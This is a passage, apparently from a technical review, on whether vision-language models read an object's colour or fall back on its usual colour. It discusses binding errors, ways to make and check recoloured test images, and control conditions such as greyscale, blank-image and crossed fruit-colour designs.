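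A model can have a better bias score than another and still be less accurate. In a similar test of materials, the diffusion classifier had a lower bias score than OpenCLIP (0.539 against 0.593) but was right only 7.9% of the time, compared with 25.9%. Scores also depend on how the caption is worded. Across twelve wordings, the diffusion classifier's score for fruit in their usual colours ranged from 0.605 to 0.820, a wider gap than the one between the two models.

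Fathi and colleagues also mapped where the generator would alter a picture to fit the caption better. For a normal carrot beside a normal aubergine, captions about the carrot's colour mostly led to changes in the aubergine. When the two vegetables had unusual colours, such captions led to changes in the carrot instead. This fits the explanation for CLIP, in which the word "carrot" already accounts for the orange but nothing in the caption accounts for the aubergine.

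A second set of maps shows which part of the picture the generator linked to the word "carrot". Given the caption "a purple carrot", the generator linked the word most strongly to the aubergine. The caption's colour influenced the link more than the name of the vegetable did, with both usual and unusual colours.

### Confusing objects of the same category

CLIP and diffusion classifiers choose between captions, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a current VLM makes the same mistake. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on photographs containing three to six objects of one kind, such as a row of cars in different colours. The questions included "What color is the leftmost car?" and "Where is the red car?" Because the objects in each group share a category, the object-identity shortcut can't explain why a model would confuse one with another.

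An error counted as misbinding if the answer matched the colour or position of another object in the group. Misbinding occurred in 5.8% of all answers from Gemini-3.5-Flash and 9.3% of those from Qwen3-VL-Plus. Rates for the five open models ranged from 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

In about 80% of the misbinding errors, the answer came from an object directly next to the right one. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Most groups had only three objects, so a model that picked one of the other objects at random would pick a direct neighbour about 60% of the time.

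Some of these errors may not involve binding. If a model misreads a beige cup as white and the next cup is white, the error counts as misbinding. An experiment by Xu and colleagues gives an idea of how common this is. They cut out the object in question with a narrow margin around it, then asked for its colour. The table shows the share of answers that matched the colour of another object in the original group.

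| Model | Whole picture | Cropped picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping more than halved the rate for LLaVA-1.5, so the other objects must have caused many of its errors. The two commercial models did no better with the crop. A crop can still contain part of a neighbouring object and also removes context, but the simplest reading is that many of the commercial models' supposed binding errors were ordinary misreadings of colour. The 5.8% for Gemini-3.5-Flash then probably overestimates how often it confuses objects.

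### When irrelevant objects change the answer

Earlier VQA models could change their answer when an object unrelated to the question changed. These models received a picture as a list of vectors, one for each object a detector had found. *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced the vectors of irrelevant objects, one at a time, with vectors from similar objects in other pictures. In one example, a model was asked the colour of a pair of shorts, and changing a signboard in the background from blue to green changed its answer from "grey" to "green".

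For a model called MCAN, 45.0% of the answers that had been correct changed after at least one such swap, with up to 20 swaps for each irrelevant object. With half as many swaps the figure was 38.1%, so the chance that any single swap would change an answer was much lower than either figure.

Gupta and colleagues then trained MCAN on human annotations of each object's category, attributes and position in place of the detector's vectors. The share of changed answers fell to 16.4%. They conclude that MCAN had relied on irrelevant objects largely because the detector described the relevant ones poorly. In a test meant to change only the attributes of irrelevant objects, such as their colour, the share fell even more, from 34.5% to 3.7%. But the two versions of that test aren't quite equivalent, because with annotations they changed only an attribute label, whereas with detector vectors they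 substituted a different object of the same category, which could differ in many other ways.

The second model, LXMERT, showed the opposite pattern. It changed 10.1% of its answers with detector vectors and 18.9% with annotations. LXMERT's earlier training included the test pictures, which may have made its answers with detector vectors unusually stable.

Current VLMs receive patches of the whole picture, so these percentages don't carry over to them. An object's surroundings can still affect the colour a VLM reports. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that a single visual token can contain both an object's identity and its colour before it enters the language model. Processing the visual tokens further inside the language model sometimes made the colour answer depend too much on the background.

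### When colour changes the category

In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), Gare, Shi and colleagues tested whether CLIP could recognise fruit and vegetables in different colours. They combined 37 kinds with nine colours to make phrases such as "purple lemon", searched the web for pictures, and removed irrelevant results. A version of CLIP named the right kind in 81.02% of ordinary test pictures but 51.25% of the new ones. Some of the wrong answers were kinds that typically have the colour shown. For example, CLIP rated a yellow aubergine as more similar to a lemon.

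Sketches and drawings among the new pictures could account for part of the 30-point drop, which Gare and colleagues attribute entirely to colour. CLIP finds such pictures hard in any colour. In the same paper, the same version of CLIP scored 55.3% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and 31.6% on a version made up of sketches. On the other hand, the search phrases paired every kind of fruit with all nine colours, including its usual one, and pictures in the usual colour should have been easier, which would have made the drop smaller. The size of the colour effect is therefore uncertain, and measuring it would require recoloured copies of the same photographs.

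Using colour to recognise an object is often sensible, since colour helps to tell a lemon from a lime. But a model relies on colour too much if it answers "lemon" when shown a yellow object that is clearly shaped like an aubergine.

### Colour changes that should make no difference

ColorBench does use recoloured copies of pictures, of fruit and other things. In its robustness test, a model must be right about all ten versions of a picture, the original and nine recoloured copies. Liang and colleagues ran the test on 493 original pictures in 2025.

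| Model | Answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-2-flash | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% | not tested |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% | not tested |

GPT-4o could have scored 46.2% even if recolouring never changed its answers, because it might have got the other 53.8% of questions wrong whatever the colours. At the other extreme, if errors are independent, a model that is right about each picture 92.6% of the time would get all ten right for about 46% of questions. By the same calculation, a score of 69.9% needs an accuracy of 96.5% per picture, so a fairly small improvement in accuracy could produce GPT-4o's large gain.

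Step-by-step reasoning may have helped GPT-4o rely less on colour, or make fewer mistakes of any kind. It hardly changed how well GPT-4o recognised colours. On ColorBench's direct questions about colour, the model's score rose from 76.3% to 77.6%, which is one more correct answer out of 76.

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues gives clearer evidence that colour can lead models to the wrong answer. When they converted pictures to greyscale and repeated the questions, most of the 32 models became more accurate on pictures of camouflaged animals, where a typical task is to count the seahorses.

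Colour can also affect how models judge text. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, showed models pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, and asked whether each was positive (scored 1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Colouring the positive words raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by as much as 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by as much as 0.48. In two LLaVA models, no colour shifted the average by more than 0.06. The effect on Qwen2-VL-7B disappeared in longer texts with the praise and criticism in separate halves, where the model's answer always matched the second half.

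A model may give colour too little weight in one task and too much in another. Qwen2-VL-7B names the new colour of most recoloured objects, and colour also influences its judgement about the meaning of words, so the claim that models ignore colour is too broad.

A model can answer a colour-swap test correctly while still relying on object identity. Suppose it is shown an aubergine recoloured yellow, misidentifies it as a lemon because of the colour, and then answers with the usual colour of lemons. The answer, "yellow", is correct, so a test that asks only about colour would count it as a success. To detect both the influence of identity on colour answers and the influence of colour on identification, the test must also ask what the object is and check whether that answer changes with the colour.

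## Making and checking recoloured images

A clean colour swap has to keep the object's shape and small variations in colour, and leave the background unchanged, as *Weak Segmentation-Guided GAN for Realistic Color Edition* (2026) requires of colour edits. According to *Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer* (2025), the viewpoint and material should also stay fixed, so that the only change is to the object's albedo, the share of each colour of light that its surface reflects.

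Photographs make this difficult because they don't record albedo, the surface's own colour, separately from the light falling on it. Each pixel mixes the two, and light that bounces off a red strawberry also tints the plate underneath.

### The Visual CounterFact procedure

To find objects with a strong usual colour, Golovanevsky and colleagues started with a psychology dataset in which people had listed the typical features of everyday things. They kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of people mentioned a particular colour. They then asked GPT-4o for the typical colours of the categories in two picture datasets and dropped categories without a strong one, such as clothes, which brought the total to 622. The final dataset has 575 objects, so the "usual colour" of at least 385 of them is GPT-4o's estimate rather than something people reported.

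For each object, the researchers searched the web with a phrase such as "a red strawberry on a white background" to find three pictures. The plain background removes clues from the surroundings. GPT-4o scored each picture on whether it showed the right object in the right colour, had a white background and looked realistic, and the researchers kept the best one. Some pictures scored zero, mostly because the object had several colours, like a zebra or a bee. They searched again for these objects without naming a colour, and dropped only those that still scored zero.

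To choose the new colour, they asked LLaVA-Next what colour the object is and picked at random from the five common colours it rated least likely. They ruled out pairs that are easily confused, such as red and orange. LLaVA-Next is also one of the three models they later tested, so it may rate the new colours as a little less likely than the other two models do.

Another way to choose the new colour is by its distance from the old one. *Error-Driven Scene Editing for 3D Grounding in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this distance in CIELAB, which gives each colour coordinates for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow, so that distances roughly match the differences people see. From a palette of 19 colours, the method picks the one farthest from the old colour. With the paper's coordinates, red is 35 units from orange, 101 from blue and 106 from turquoise, so a red object would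 become turquoise. Turquoise is a poor choice for a naming test because people may reasonably call it "blue" or "green". Blue is almost as far from red and has a clearer name.

Golovanevsky and colleagues masked the object using SAM2, a model that outlines objects in pictures, then changed the hue of the pixels inside the mask. They describe automatic checks on the original pictures, but do not mention people checking that the recoloured copies had the intended colour.

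### What a hue shift does to a pixel

A pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G and B, each from 0 to 255) can also be written as hue, saturation and value, or HSV. Hue is the position on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation measures how far the colour is from grey, and value measures brightness. If M is the largest of the three numbers and m the smallest, then

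value = M / 255

saturation = (M − m) / M

hue = 60° × (G − B) / (M − m), when red is the largest

Similar formulas give the hue when green or blue is the largest.

A pixel on a red strawberry might have R = 200, G = 40 and B = 40. Its hue is 0°, its saturation is 160/200 = 0.8, and its value is 200/255 ≈ 0.78. To make the pixel blue, the edit changes the hue to 240° and keeps the saturation and value the same. The blue channel becomes 200 and the red and green channels become 40, which gives (40, 40, 200).

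The table applies the same edit to other pixels. Its last column shows what happens if the edit also forces the saturation to 0.8.

| Pixel | Original | Hue set to 240° | Saturation also set to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, well lit | 200, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 200 | 40, 40, 200 |
| Strawberry, in shadow | 100, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 100 | 20, 20, 100 |
| Strawberry, shiny highlight | 240, 216, 216 | 216, 216, 240 | 48, 48, 240 |
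| White object | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 | 51, 51, 255 |
| Grey object | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 128, 128 | 26, 26, 128 |
| Black object | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 | 4, 4, 20 |

On the strawberry, the shadow stays dark and the highlight stays pale, so the fruit keeps its texture and shading. White, grey and black pixels don't change, because their red, green and blue values are equal. Their saturation is therefore zero, and changing the hue has no effect. Real grey objects often have a slight tint, but changing its hue makes a difference too small to see. For example, a pixel of (130, 126, 126) becomes (126, 126, 130).

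A hue shift leaves a white swan white. A model that answers "white" for both the original and the shifted image is right, but a scoring program with "blue" as the correct answer for the shifted image will count the second answer as a failure to notice the change.

Golovanevsky and colleagues wrote special rules for such objects. Raising the saturation is enough for a white object, but it turns a grey one dark blue and leaves a black one looking black, so a black object needs more brightness too. Raising the saturation everywhere also wipes out highlights, as the third row shows. Nemitz and colleagues, who coloured in line drawings, avoided part of the problem by excluding objects that are usually black or white from their normally coloured set.

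Shifting the hue of a coloured object can also change its luminance. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value in HSV, but on a standard screen yellow has about 13 times the luminance of blue, so a banana turned blue in this way also becomes much darker. Hue shifts also can't produce every colour. Brown is roughly a dark orange, so changing only the hue of a bright red strawberry can't make it brown.

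A mask that covers too much of the object can also make the model's answers ambiguous. A strawberry's leaves have a hue of about 120°. If the mask includes them and the edit adds 240° to every hue, the red flesh turns blue, but the leaves move to 360°, which is red. A model that answers "red" may then be describing the leaves rather than relying on the strawberry's usual colour.

### Image generators and rendered scenes

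An image generator can recolour an object from a written instruction. Wang and colleagues told Google's Gemini to change an animal from one named colour to another, keep it recognisable, and preserve the background, lighting and camera angle. The generator repaints the surface and can change more than its hue, so it can recolour a black raven as easily as a pink flamingo. But it isn't guaranteed to leave the other pixels unchanged. *Color Bind* (2025) reports that image generators have difficulty matching each colour to the right object and producing the exact shade.

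Rendering avoids both by building the picture from a description. In *VICO*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited CLEVR scenes to make training examples. Each scene comes with a scene graph, a structured list of its objects and their properties. Their system changes an entry, renders the scene again and reruns the question's program to get the new answer. It rejects pictures that fail to render properly or make the question ambiguous, for example when "the red cube" now fits two cubes.

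| Method | What it controls | What it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Masked hue shift | Shape, texture and everything outside the mask | White, grey and black parts keep their colour; a poor mask leaves a rim of the old colour or recolours the background; tinted reflections remain |
| Generative edit | The named colour, usually with plausible shading | Texture, shape or background may change; the colour may land on the wrong object |
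| Rendered scene | Exact colour, position and lighting | Objects may look artificial, and simple shapes have no usual colour |

To test the effect of an object's usual colour, a researcher would need convincing 3D models of strawberries and bananas in place of CLEVR's simple shapes. Rendering would then be the cleanest of the three methods, because recolouring the fruit would also change the tint it casts on the plate.

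A test that varies how much of the object is coloured also needs to keep the same areas coloured as it adds more. Nemitz and colleagues coloured their drawings in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, in a random but fixed order, so a drawing that is 40% coloured contains all the coloured blocks of the 20% version, plus more. If the model's answer changes between the two, the cause is the added colour rather than a different arrangement of blocks.

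### How many edits succeed

Recolouring objects in ordinary photographs is harder than recolouring them on white backgrounds. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested AI models that grade other models' answers about pictures, and wanted to include recoloured photographs from the GQA dataset. They first had an image generator repaint the objects, but people accepted about 60 to 70% of the edits. They then used masks to select the objects and shifted the hue within them, which had a 55% acceptance rate at first. After seven rounds of fixes, including better masks, larger objects and a wider gap between the old and new hues, the rate levelled off at 70% in a review of 100 pictures. They left GQA out of their results because they had required 95%.

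Of the 30 failures, 16 were recolourings that people couldn't see. In seven others, the scene contained a second object like the target, and in the remaining seven, the edited thing didn't look like the object named. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that, in tests based on edited pictures generally, an edit that doesn't reach the model lowers its score just as ignoring the picture would. Failed edits therefore tend to make a model look worse than it is.

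Wang and colleagues had a higher success rate in their October 2026 study, accepting 120 of 135 colour edits (88.9%) but only 36.4% of edits that changed an animal's number of legs. Two annotators judged each picture without knowing the intended colour, choosing from the same six options as the models. The researchers kept a picture only if both annotators chose the intended colour and found no quality problems, such as visible editing boundaries or breaks in the texture. They could therefore reject a picture whose colour was right.

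The 89% and 70% figures come from different kinds of pictures, so they don't show that generative editing works better. Each picture in the October study had one animal as its central object, whereas GQA contains everyday scenes full of other things. On the GQA photographs, repainting with a generator did no better than the final version of the hue shift. Both studies show that unchecked edits can produce error rates as large as the effects under study. The edits by Carragher and colleagues had the same problem.

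### Giving both pictures the same history

Generated pictures can differ from photographs in texture, sharpness and other ways unrelated to the question. If the original is a photograph and the copy is generated, a model might do worse on the copy because of these differences. Wang and colleagues therefore used Gemini to make both. In their colour task, Gemini generated pictures of normally coloured animals from scratch and then edited them. In tasks that started from existing pictures, such as counting legs, it first regenerated the originals, reproducing each scene as closely as possible.

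The two sets of images aren't perfectly matched, because images of normally coloured animals went through Gemini once and recoloured ones twice. Asking Gemini to "change" a pink flamingo to pink, for example, would give the originals a second pass too.

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReactBench* that pictures made entirely by a generator may not represent the real world, so they edited photographs instead. Their edits change various attributes, not only colour. In one, a squirrel's soft grey fur becomes spiky quills. For colour, regenerating photographs before editing them, as Wang and colleagues did for other tasks, seems the better compromise because the scenes still come from real pictures and both versions carry similar traces.

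### Checks before testing a model

An edit that keeps the object's colour can show whether the editing process itself affects the model's answers. A generator can be instructed to give the object the colour it already has. Reapplying the original hue with a hue shift returns nearly the same pixels, so it would reveal nothing about errors at the edge of the mask. A small shift that keeps the same colour name, or a shift applied to an irrelevant part of the picture, is more informative.

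Khanbayov and Kurban tried the second option. They compared their usual baseline, a re-saved picture, with one where they had used the editing tool on a region that didn't matter. Across eight models and four datasets, switching baselines changed their main score, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.025 on average and 0.125 at most. Traces of editing therefore made little difference in their tests. But their pictures were largely charts and diagrams, which are probably easier to edit cleanly than photographs, so anyone running a colour-swap test should repeat the check on their own pictures.

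People should name both the colour and the object in each recoloured image without seeing the original or knowing the intended answer. Checking the colour alone isn't enough, because a flamingo turned red may look like a scarlet ibis, which is usually red. The image would then no longer show an object in an unusual colour. Annotators who already know the animal and only choose its colour from a list could miss this.

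Two people are also too few for shades near a border between colour names. If 70% of people would call a shade "red", 49% of such pictures will pass when two annotators must agree, and about 17% will pass when five must. The annotators need normal colour vision, and it helps to include an obviously wrong option. Nemitz and colleagues offered a colour that wasn't in the drawing and excluded eight of their 183 participants for choosing it more than twice.

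The annotators should see each picture at the resolution the model receives. If the model shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224, an object that was 60 pixels wide becomes only 13 pixels wide, less than one 16-pixel patch. An annotator who sees the full-size picture may see a clear blue that the model receives as a faint smudge. Wang and colleagues reduced their pictures to 512 by 512 pixels after the annotators had approved them. Shrinking the pictures matters little when the colour covers a large animal, but it could matter a lot for a strawberry in a bowl.

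Some pictures are best left out even if the edit worked. The most obvious are those with borderline hues, which caused many of the errors on Visual CounterFact. Coloured lighting causes a different problem, because people allow for it when they judge an object's colour, but pixel values and simple hue shifts do not correct for it. A white cup under a warm lamp might have pixels of (230, 180, 120), which have a hue of 33° and look orange in isolation, yet most people would call the cup white.

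If an object has several colours, the question should ask about one part of it, or the object should be left out of the test. Shifting the hue of a bee turns its yellow stripes blue but leaves the black ones black, so "black" is a reasonable answer to a question about the bee's colour both before and after the change. Visual CounterFact's second search added some multicoloured objects to the dataset, and a stricter test would remove them.

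## Control conditions that separate colour reading from object identity

A model can answer "red" for several reasons even when everyone agrees that the picture shows a blue strawberry. Each explanation predicts how the model will answer when the picture or the question changes. A control condition is an extra picture or question for which some of those predictions differ.

### What each explanation predicts

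Five explanations cover most answers to a question about an object's colour:

- The model reads the colour from the object's surface.
- It recognises the object in the picture and gives that object's usual colour.
- It takes the object's name from the question and gives the usual colour, whatever the picture shows.
- It can't perceive the colour, or has no suitable name for it, and guesses.
- It gives the colour of another object in the picture.

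A model takes the object-identity shortcut if it answers from the object it recognises or from the object's name. In the table, we assume that a model taking either form of the shortcut still reads the colour of objects that have no usual colour, such as cars. The starting picture is a blue strawberry beside a green cup. The strawberry has no leaves because they would be green like the cup. The question is "What colour is this strawberry?" unless the table gives another.

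| Control | Reads the colour | Uses the recognised object | Uses the name | Can't perceive or name the colour | Uses another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | blue | red | red | guess | green |
| Blue car in place of the strawberry ("this car") | blue | blue | blue | guess | green |
| Blue patch alone ("this patch") | blue | blue | blue | guess | blue |
| Strawberry turned grey | grey | red | red | guess | green |
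| Question says "this fruit" | blue | red | blue | guess | green |
| Blank image | no strawberry | no strawberry | red | no strawberry | no strawberry |
| Cup repainted black | blue | red | red | guess | black |
| Blue banana in place of the strawberry ("this fruit") | blue | yellow | blue | guess | green |

A model that can't make out the blue may guess the object's usual colour, red, so the starting picture can't separate poor perception from reliance on object identity. The car and the patch separate the two because neither has a usual colour.

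### Crossing object with colour

The core of the test is four pictures: a red strawberry, a yellow strawberry, a red banana and a yellow banana. Each colour is usual for one fruit and unusual for the other. The table shows the answers when a green cup stands beside the fruit and the question names the fruit. For simplicity, it assumes that a model that can't perceive the colour always answers "red".

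| Picture | Reads the colour | Uses the object or its name | Always answers "red" | Uses the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red strawberry | red | red | red | green |
| Yellow strawberry | yellow | red | red | green |
| Red banana | red | yellow | red | green |
| Yellow banana | yellow | yellow | red | green |
| Right answers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A model that uses the shortcut and one that always answers "red" would each get two of the four pictures right, but not the same two. The shortcut fails on the two unusual pictures, the yellow strawberry and the red banana, while the constant answer fails on the yellow strawberry and the yellow banana. A test with only strawberries couldn't distinguish these models, because both would call every strawberry red. A model that picked "red" or "yellow" at random would be right about half the time on each picture.

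Repeating the question with "this fruit" in place of "strawberry" tests whether a model infers the colour from the name or from recognising the object in the picture. If the model relies on the name, its errors should disappear, but if it relies on recognising the strawberry, it should still call it red.

The set also contains two kinds of comparison. One changes only the colour, from a red strawberry to a yellow one. The other compares the red strawberry with a red banana, so a model that reads the colour should give the same answer for both. If it answers "red" for the strawberry but "yellow" for the banana, it is relying on the object's category.

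Red bananas and pale yellow strawberries exist, so a model may have seen them in training, and the test also needs other pairs of objects. Colour can also change what the model takes the object to be, as when CLIP rated a yellow aubergine as more like a lemon. Asking "What fruit is this?" as a separate question shows whether the model still recognises the object in each colour.

The fruit can still influence a model that gives four right answers. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 99% for the yellow banana and 70% for the yellow strawberry, it answers "yellow" both times, and the difference appears only in the probabilities.

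### A swap between two unusual colours

When an edit turns a red strawberry yellow and the model still answers "red", it both repeats its earlier answer and gives the usual colour of strawberries. The model may have repeated "red" for reasons unrelated to strawberries. It may have received both pictures in one conversation, which made Qwen3.6-Plus repeat its answer far more often in the VisualFLIP tests. The edit may also have left a rim of red pixels around the fruit.

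A swap that starts from an unusual colour separates the two. Suppose a researcher makes a blue strawberry and then turns it yellow.

| Explanation | Blue strawberry | Yellow copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the colour | blue | yellow |
| Returns the usual colour | red | red |
| Reads the first picture and repeats that answer | blue | blue |

If the model answers "blue" for the yellow copy, something has carried over from the first version, since the usual red of strawberries can't explain that answer. An answer of "red" suggests that the model is relying on the usual colour, unless the researcher started from a widely shared photograph of a red strawberry, which the model may remember. Using a newly generated or rendered strawberry rules this out.

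Adding one colour, blue, to the crossed design is enough to include this control. Blue is unusual for both fruits, so the strawberry can change from blue to yellow and the banana from blue to red.

### Objects without a usual colour, and colour without an object

A blue car shows whether the model can name that blue on a real object. If it calls the car blue and the strawberry red, weak colour perception is an unlikely explanation. If it gets both wrong equally often, the researcher need not assume that it relies on object identity. The car should fill about as much of the picture as the strawberry, and the researcher should recolour both in the same way.

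Plain shapes are easier to make. Nemitz and colleagues used them to show that models named colours for uncoloured drawings only when the drawings showed recognisable objects. But plain shapes are also easier to see than real objects, so a comparison with shapes alone could overstate the effect of an object's usual colour.

Showing the model only a patch of colour removes the object. A crop from the strawberry's surface keeps the exact shade and lighting, but it may also keep the seeds, which could reveal the object. Averaging the crop to a single colour removes them. Patches also show what the model calls a shade, which doesn't always match the researcher's name for it.

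Models differ considerably in which colours they name consistently. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) showed five small open models squares in hues taken every 5 degrees around a colour wheel of fixed lightness. Each hue appeared three times, in different sizes and positions, and counted as stable only if the model gave it the same name each time. Green was the only colour on which all five agreed. LLaVA-1.5-7B had four stable names, while the others had six. Qwen3-VL-4B had no stable red, partly because the wheel's "red" was a pale RGB (238, 146, 146) that the model reasonably called pink.

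If a model calls the patch pink, calling a strawberry of the same shade pink isn't a mistake. An answer key can easily get this wrong. Frontera Del Valle concluded that the model was right and his own key was wrong for 7 of 24 new hues. The key listed these hues as yellow, orange or purple, while the model called them brown, green or blue.

A model that can name the colour of a large, flat patch may still fail to read the same blue on a small, shaded fruit. The patch should therefore match the strawberry's size and position, and adding a version with similar shading also helps.

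### Taking away the colour, the name or the picture

A greyscale picture keeps the strawberry's shape but removes its colour, so a model that answers "red" can't have read that colour from the strawberry's surface. To check that the conversion removes the colour information, Chen and colleagues made greyscale copies of the recoloured pictures in Visual CounterFact and trained probes to predict the new colour. The probes did little better than always guessing the most common colour.

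They also asked each model three questions about greyscale pictures: the object's colour in the image, its typical colour in the real world, and what it was. The models seldom gave the right answer to the first question, "gray". The other two questions help to interpret those failures. Molmo named the typical colour for 44.5% of objects, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for 4.1%, although PaliGemma recognised the most objects (61.3%, against 53.0% for Molmo). A model can't use an object's identity to infer its colour if it doesn't recognise the object, so the greyscale control needs the question about identity too. PaliGemma's low score for typical colours probably wasn't due to missing knowledge, because probes recovered those colours from its visual tokens far more often than the model named them.

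The greyscale control has two weaknesses. First, people readily say that the strawberry in a black-and-white photograph is red, and a model may interpret the question the same way. Turning only the strawberry grey and leaving the rest of the picture in colour makes "grey" the clear answer. Second, the control only tests what a model does when there is no colour to see. A model might answer "red" for the grey strawberry but "blue" for a blue one, which would mean that it uses the usual colour only when no other colour is visible.

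A researcher can test whether the name in the question matters by replacing "this strawberry" with "this fruit" or "this object". Wang and colleagues use a version in which the question refers only to a "target object". They caution that a model may then do badly because the task is unclear, so their scores without worked examples don't measure vision alone. This confusion is less likely when the picture has one prominent object.

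If the model still answers "red" when the question doesn't name the object, it must have identified the object from the picture. Wang and colleagues tested this with a colour question that doesn't name the species. They used a tool that assigns rough meanings to visual tokens to find the tokens that stood for the species, then blocked them while the model answered. Accuracy on the colour task rose by 15.0 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 9.2 points for Gemma-4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen unrelated tokens helped less. Some of the blocked species tokens may also have carried the colour, which makes the improvement more convincing. This is good evidence that recognising the animal caused some of the colour errors, although the accuracy gains combine results for normally and abnormally coloured animals.

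Replacing the image with a blank one tests what a model can answer from the question alone. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked 15 open models questions about things shown in diagrams, first with the diagram and then with a blank image. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Some models did nearly as well without the diagram as with it, even though the researchers had tried to remove questions that didn't need one. They estimated the overall contribution of such language cues at about 15%.

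One of their questions asked which colour stood for the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, Llama 3.2 90B reasoned that the channel would have a colour distinct from the others and correctly chose teal. Television channels have no usual colour, so this answer came from the options or from luck. In a strawberry test, accuracy on blank images would reflect both such guesses and the object-identity shortcut. It is more useful to measure how often the model names the usual colour when offered several plausible alternatives.

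High scores without images are common in other tests too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten subject areas, reports that for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image, though five models have more chances than one to be right by luck. Seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the subject.

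A blank white image poses a problem in colour tests, because a model that answers "white" may be reporting the colour of the image itself. Some models also fail to process blank images normally. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, tried a plain single-colour image as a stand-in for no image but abandoned it, partly because some commercial models returned error messages.

The alternatives are to attach no image or an unrelated one. *MIRAGE* (2026) sends questions with no image and no warning that one is missing, then counts the responses that neither mention this nor express uncertainty. It adds "Answer based on the image." to questions that would make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon. The same sentence would help with questions about strawberries. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests blank or noisy images and unrelated images as separate conditions.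 Pairing a street scene with a question about a strawberry is a useful addition, since the model receives plenty of visual information but none about the fruit.

None of these versions shows that a model ignores pictures when it has them, because a model that reads colour well may still answer "red" when there is no colour to read.

### Changing the other objects

Repainting the cup tests whether the model is giving the cup's colour as the strawberry's. If the answer changes from "green" to "black" when the cup does, the model is reading a colour but attaching it to the wrong object. If the answer stays "red", it isn't coming from the cup.

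Agarwal and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, removing irrelevant objects instead of repainting them. Three VQA models of the time changed between 6.5% and 17.9% of their answers. One question was about the colour of a balloon in a picture that also contained a pink umbrella, and removing the umbrella corrected the answer. The models had probably been reporting the umbrella's colour.

A model's answer can also change because the edit damaged the picture. Three people checked 4,960 edited pictures for which at least one model had changed its answer, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the original answer still held. This check doesn't rule out damage too slight for people to notice.

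Agarwal and colleagues argue that such damage can't explain why some wrong answers became right. The models chose from about 3,000 answers, so a random change would hit the right one only once in 3,000 times, yet the least stable model changed from a wrong answer to the right one after 6.9% of edits. But this calculation assumes that all 3,000 answers are equally likely. A model that rates "pink" and "white" almost equally likely can switch between them after a small disturbance. For the same model, removing objects that covered less than 1% of the picture spoiled nearly as many right answers (about 7%) as removing objects ten times larger (8.7%), which looks at least partly like general instability. Repainting a piece of empty background would measure that instability directly.

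A test needs both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. A model that always gives the same answer will pass any test that uses only irrelevant edits, and one that changes its answer at random will sometimes appear to detect a colour swap.

Asking two questions about one picture can separate colour reading from object identity without editing the picture. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) collected 11,251 pairs of questions about photographs, such as "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?" The two animals have different colours, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that uses only the category always fails because it gives the same answer to both questions.

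The study tested small classifiers trained on frozen image encoders, so its scores don't describe full VLMs. A classifier that saw only the questions got 2.3% of the pairs right. It could score above zero because the two questions differ by a word. Adding a single vector that summarised the whole picture raised the score to about 4%, and using the question to select the relevant patches raised it to 17.0%. A classifier that was given the object's location reached only 33.0%. The researchers attributed this low score largely to noisy labels, objects with several colours and the need to get both answers right.

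They also made synthetic pictures in which a target shape stood among 10 to 50 others. They then swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, so the picture as a whole contained the same colours and shapes as before. Classifiers that used a summary of the whole picture got both versions right about 3% of the time, close to chance, while one that could select patches did so 93.5% of the time. When the target appeared alone, every classifier was right at least 99.6% of the time, so a test with one object on a white background would have missed the problem.

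Frontera Del Valle applies a similar exchange to a VLM, in a procedure he calls a cue crossover. Each picture shows four coloured squares. In one picture, for example, the left square is red and the right one is blue, and a second picture swaps those two colours. He records how strongly the model favours "red" over "blue". If the model links each colour to its position, this preference should fall when the question is about the left square and rise when it is about the right one. It should stay about the same for a square that didn't change. A model that registers the colours but not their positions would not show these opposite shifts.

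Qwen3-VL-4B showed the reversal clearly when it answered in colour words. On the study's scale, the gap between the two shifts was 9.27, while the effect on the unchanged square never exceeded 0.55. Squares have no usual colour, so this result concerns only binding.

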